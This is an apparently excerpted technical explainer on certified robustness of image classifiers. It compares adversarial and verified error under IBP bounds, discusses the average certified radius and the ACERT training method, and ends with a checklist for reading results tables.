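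When exact verification is too slow, verified error has to come from fast bounds. Gowal and colleagues used IBP's bounds for a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons, trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At 1/255, its PGD error was 90.88% and its verified error was 93.87%. A complete verifier might reduce this within-network gap of 2.99 points. An adversarially trained network had a PGD error of 70.03%, so the between-network gap is nearly 24 points, of which at most 2.99 could come from the lack of exact verification.

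### Subsets of the test set and mixed rows

Complete verification takes so long that some papers certify only part of the test set. On MNIST at 0.1, Xiao and colleagues estimated the errors of one network from 1,000 images. A certified accuracy near 35%, estimated from 1,000 random images, has a standard error of about 1.5 points, more than twice MTL-IBP's within-network gap at 8/255. If a paper measured adversarial accuracy on all 10,000 images and certified accuracy on only 1,000, chance could double a gap that small or make it negative. Using the same images for both tests prevents negative gaps, though the estimate can still be imprecise.

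Taking the best figure from each column can also misstate the gap, because the two figures may come from different networks. In the 2018 sweep, the medium IBP network for MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1 had a PGD error of 2.11% and a verified error of 2.23%, a gap of 0.12 percentage points. The large network had errors of 1.89% and 2.32%, a gap of 0.43 points. Subtracting the lowest PGD error from the lowest verified error gives 0.34 points, which is not the gap of either network.

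Gowal and colleagues avoid this by taking every figure in a row from one network. But the network can change from row to row. Of their four IBP rows for MNIST, only those for perturbation budgets from 0.2 to 0.4 show how the gap grows for a fixed network.

### Certified accuracy over many radii

A results table usually gives certified accuracy at one or two budgets, but a curve can show it at every ε from 0 to a chosen maximum. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as fewer images can be certified. Gowal and colleagues plotted such curves for MNIST up to ε = 0.45. Their bold lines show the accuracy achieved with the best training radius at each ε, so one bold line can combine results from several networks. The faded lines show individual networks.

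Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) argue in *Adaptive Certified Training* that focusing on one large budget has produced networks with too little clean accuracy to be practical. They summarise certified accuracy across budgets with the average certified radius. An image's certified radius is the largest ε, up to a chosen maximum, at which the verifier can certify it, or zero if the network misclassifies the image.

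The average certified radius, divided by the maximum radius, equals the average height of the certified accuracy curve. Suppose the maximum is 8/255 and three images have certified radii of 0, 4/255 and 8/255. Their average is 4/255, half the maximum. Certified accuracy is two thirds up to 4/255 and one third from there to 8/255, so the curve's average height is also one half.

The ACERT training method gives every image its own training radius. IBP's lower bound on the margin falls as ε grows, and the certified radius is the ε at which the bound reaches zero. A root-finding program finds this radius for each image, and training minimises the IBP loss at that radius. An image that the network misclassifies gets a radius of zero, which leaves only the ordinary loss. Two iterations of the root finder were enough, but each training step still took about 3.3 times as long as with IBP.

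The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks with a maximum radius of 8.8/255. The weight is the share of the training loss that comes from clean images. Nurlanov and colleagues calculated every certificate with IBP bounds.

| Training method (weight) | Clean accuracy, % | Certified at 8/255, % | Average certified radius, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (0) | 48.94 | 34.97 | 41.23 |
| IBP (0.8) | 62.84 | 23.71 | 40.70 |
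| ACERT (0) | 62.21 | 26.61 | 41.80 |
| ACERT (0.25) | 64.63 | 24.41 | 41.20 |

At 8/255, plain IBP is more than eight points ahead of the other three networks, but over the whole range the four are almost tied because the other three certify more images at small radii. Most of the change comes from the weight on clean images rather than the adaptive radii. At nearly equal clean accuracy, ACERT with a weight of 0 certifies 2.9 points more at 8/255 than IBP with a weight of 0.8, and its average radius is 1.1 points higher.

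ACERT's advantage is larger when clean accuracy has to be higher. At 75% clean accuracy, its average certified radius is 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for IBP. On TinyImageNet at 38% clean accuracy, the figures are 14% for ACERT and 7% for IBP.

Nurlanov and colleagues also combine clean accuracy and the average radius into a single score, the square root of their product. Plain IBP scores 44.91, IBP with a weight of 0.8 scores 50.49, and the better ACERT network scores 51.58. The score gives extra weight to clean accuracy, which is already the curve's value at a budget of zero. Choosing a lower maximum radius favours networks that do well only at small budgets.

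A curve computed from IBP's bounds alone would also be misleading for networks such as MTL-IBP's at 2/255, where those bounds certify almost no images. A complete verifier would give a fairer curve, but it would have to test many images at several radii, and one radius can already take days. A practical compromise would be to verify at three or four radii and plot adversarial accuracy at the same radii. The distance between the two curves would then be the gap between that network's empirical and certified accuracy at each radius.

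### A checklist for reading a results table

1. Check whether the adversarial and certified figures come from the same network. If they don't, their difference is a between-network gap.
2. Convert errors to accuracies, and look at clean accuracy before judging whether a small gap is good news.
3. Check the exact budget and its scale. Some results listed under 8/255 use 0.03, which is 7.65/255, and budgets measured after rescaling the pixel values are not directly comparable.
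4. Find the name of the attack and its numbers of steps and restarts. PGD with 20 steps and no restarts can leave several points of avoidable gap.
5. Find out which verifier produced the certified figure, how long it had for each image and how the paper counts undecided images.
6. Look for the number of test images behind each figure, and read a dash or "≈0" as a failure to prove robustness.
7. Compare the training radius and network size from row to row before treating a column as a trend.
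8. Check whether the figures come from one run, an average or the best of several. Over three runs at 8/255, Melis and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.90 points in MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, which is larger than many of the reported differences between methods.
9. For a between-network gap, check that the adversarial baseline is well trained, and compare the sizes of the networks and the amounts of training data.
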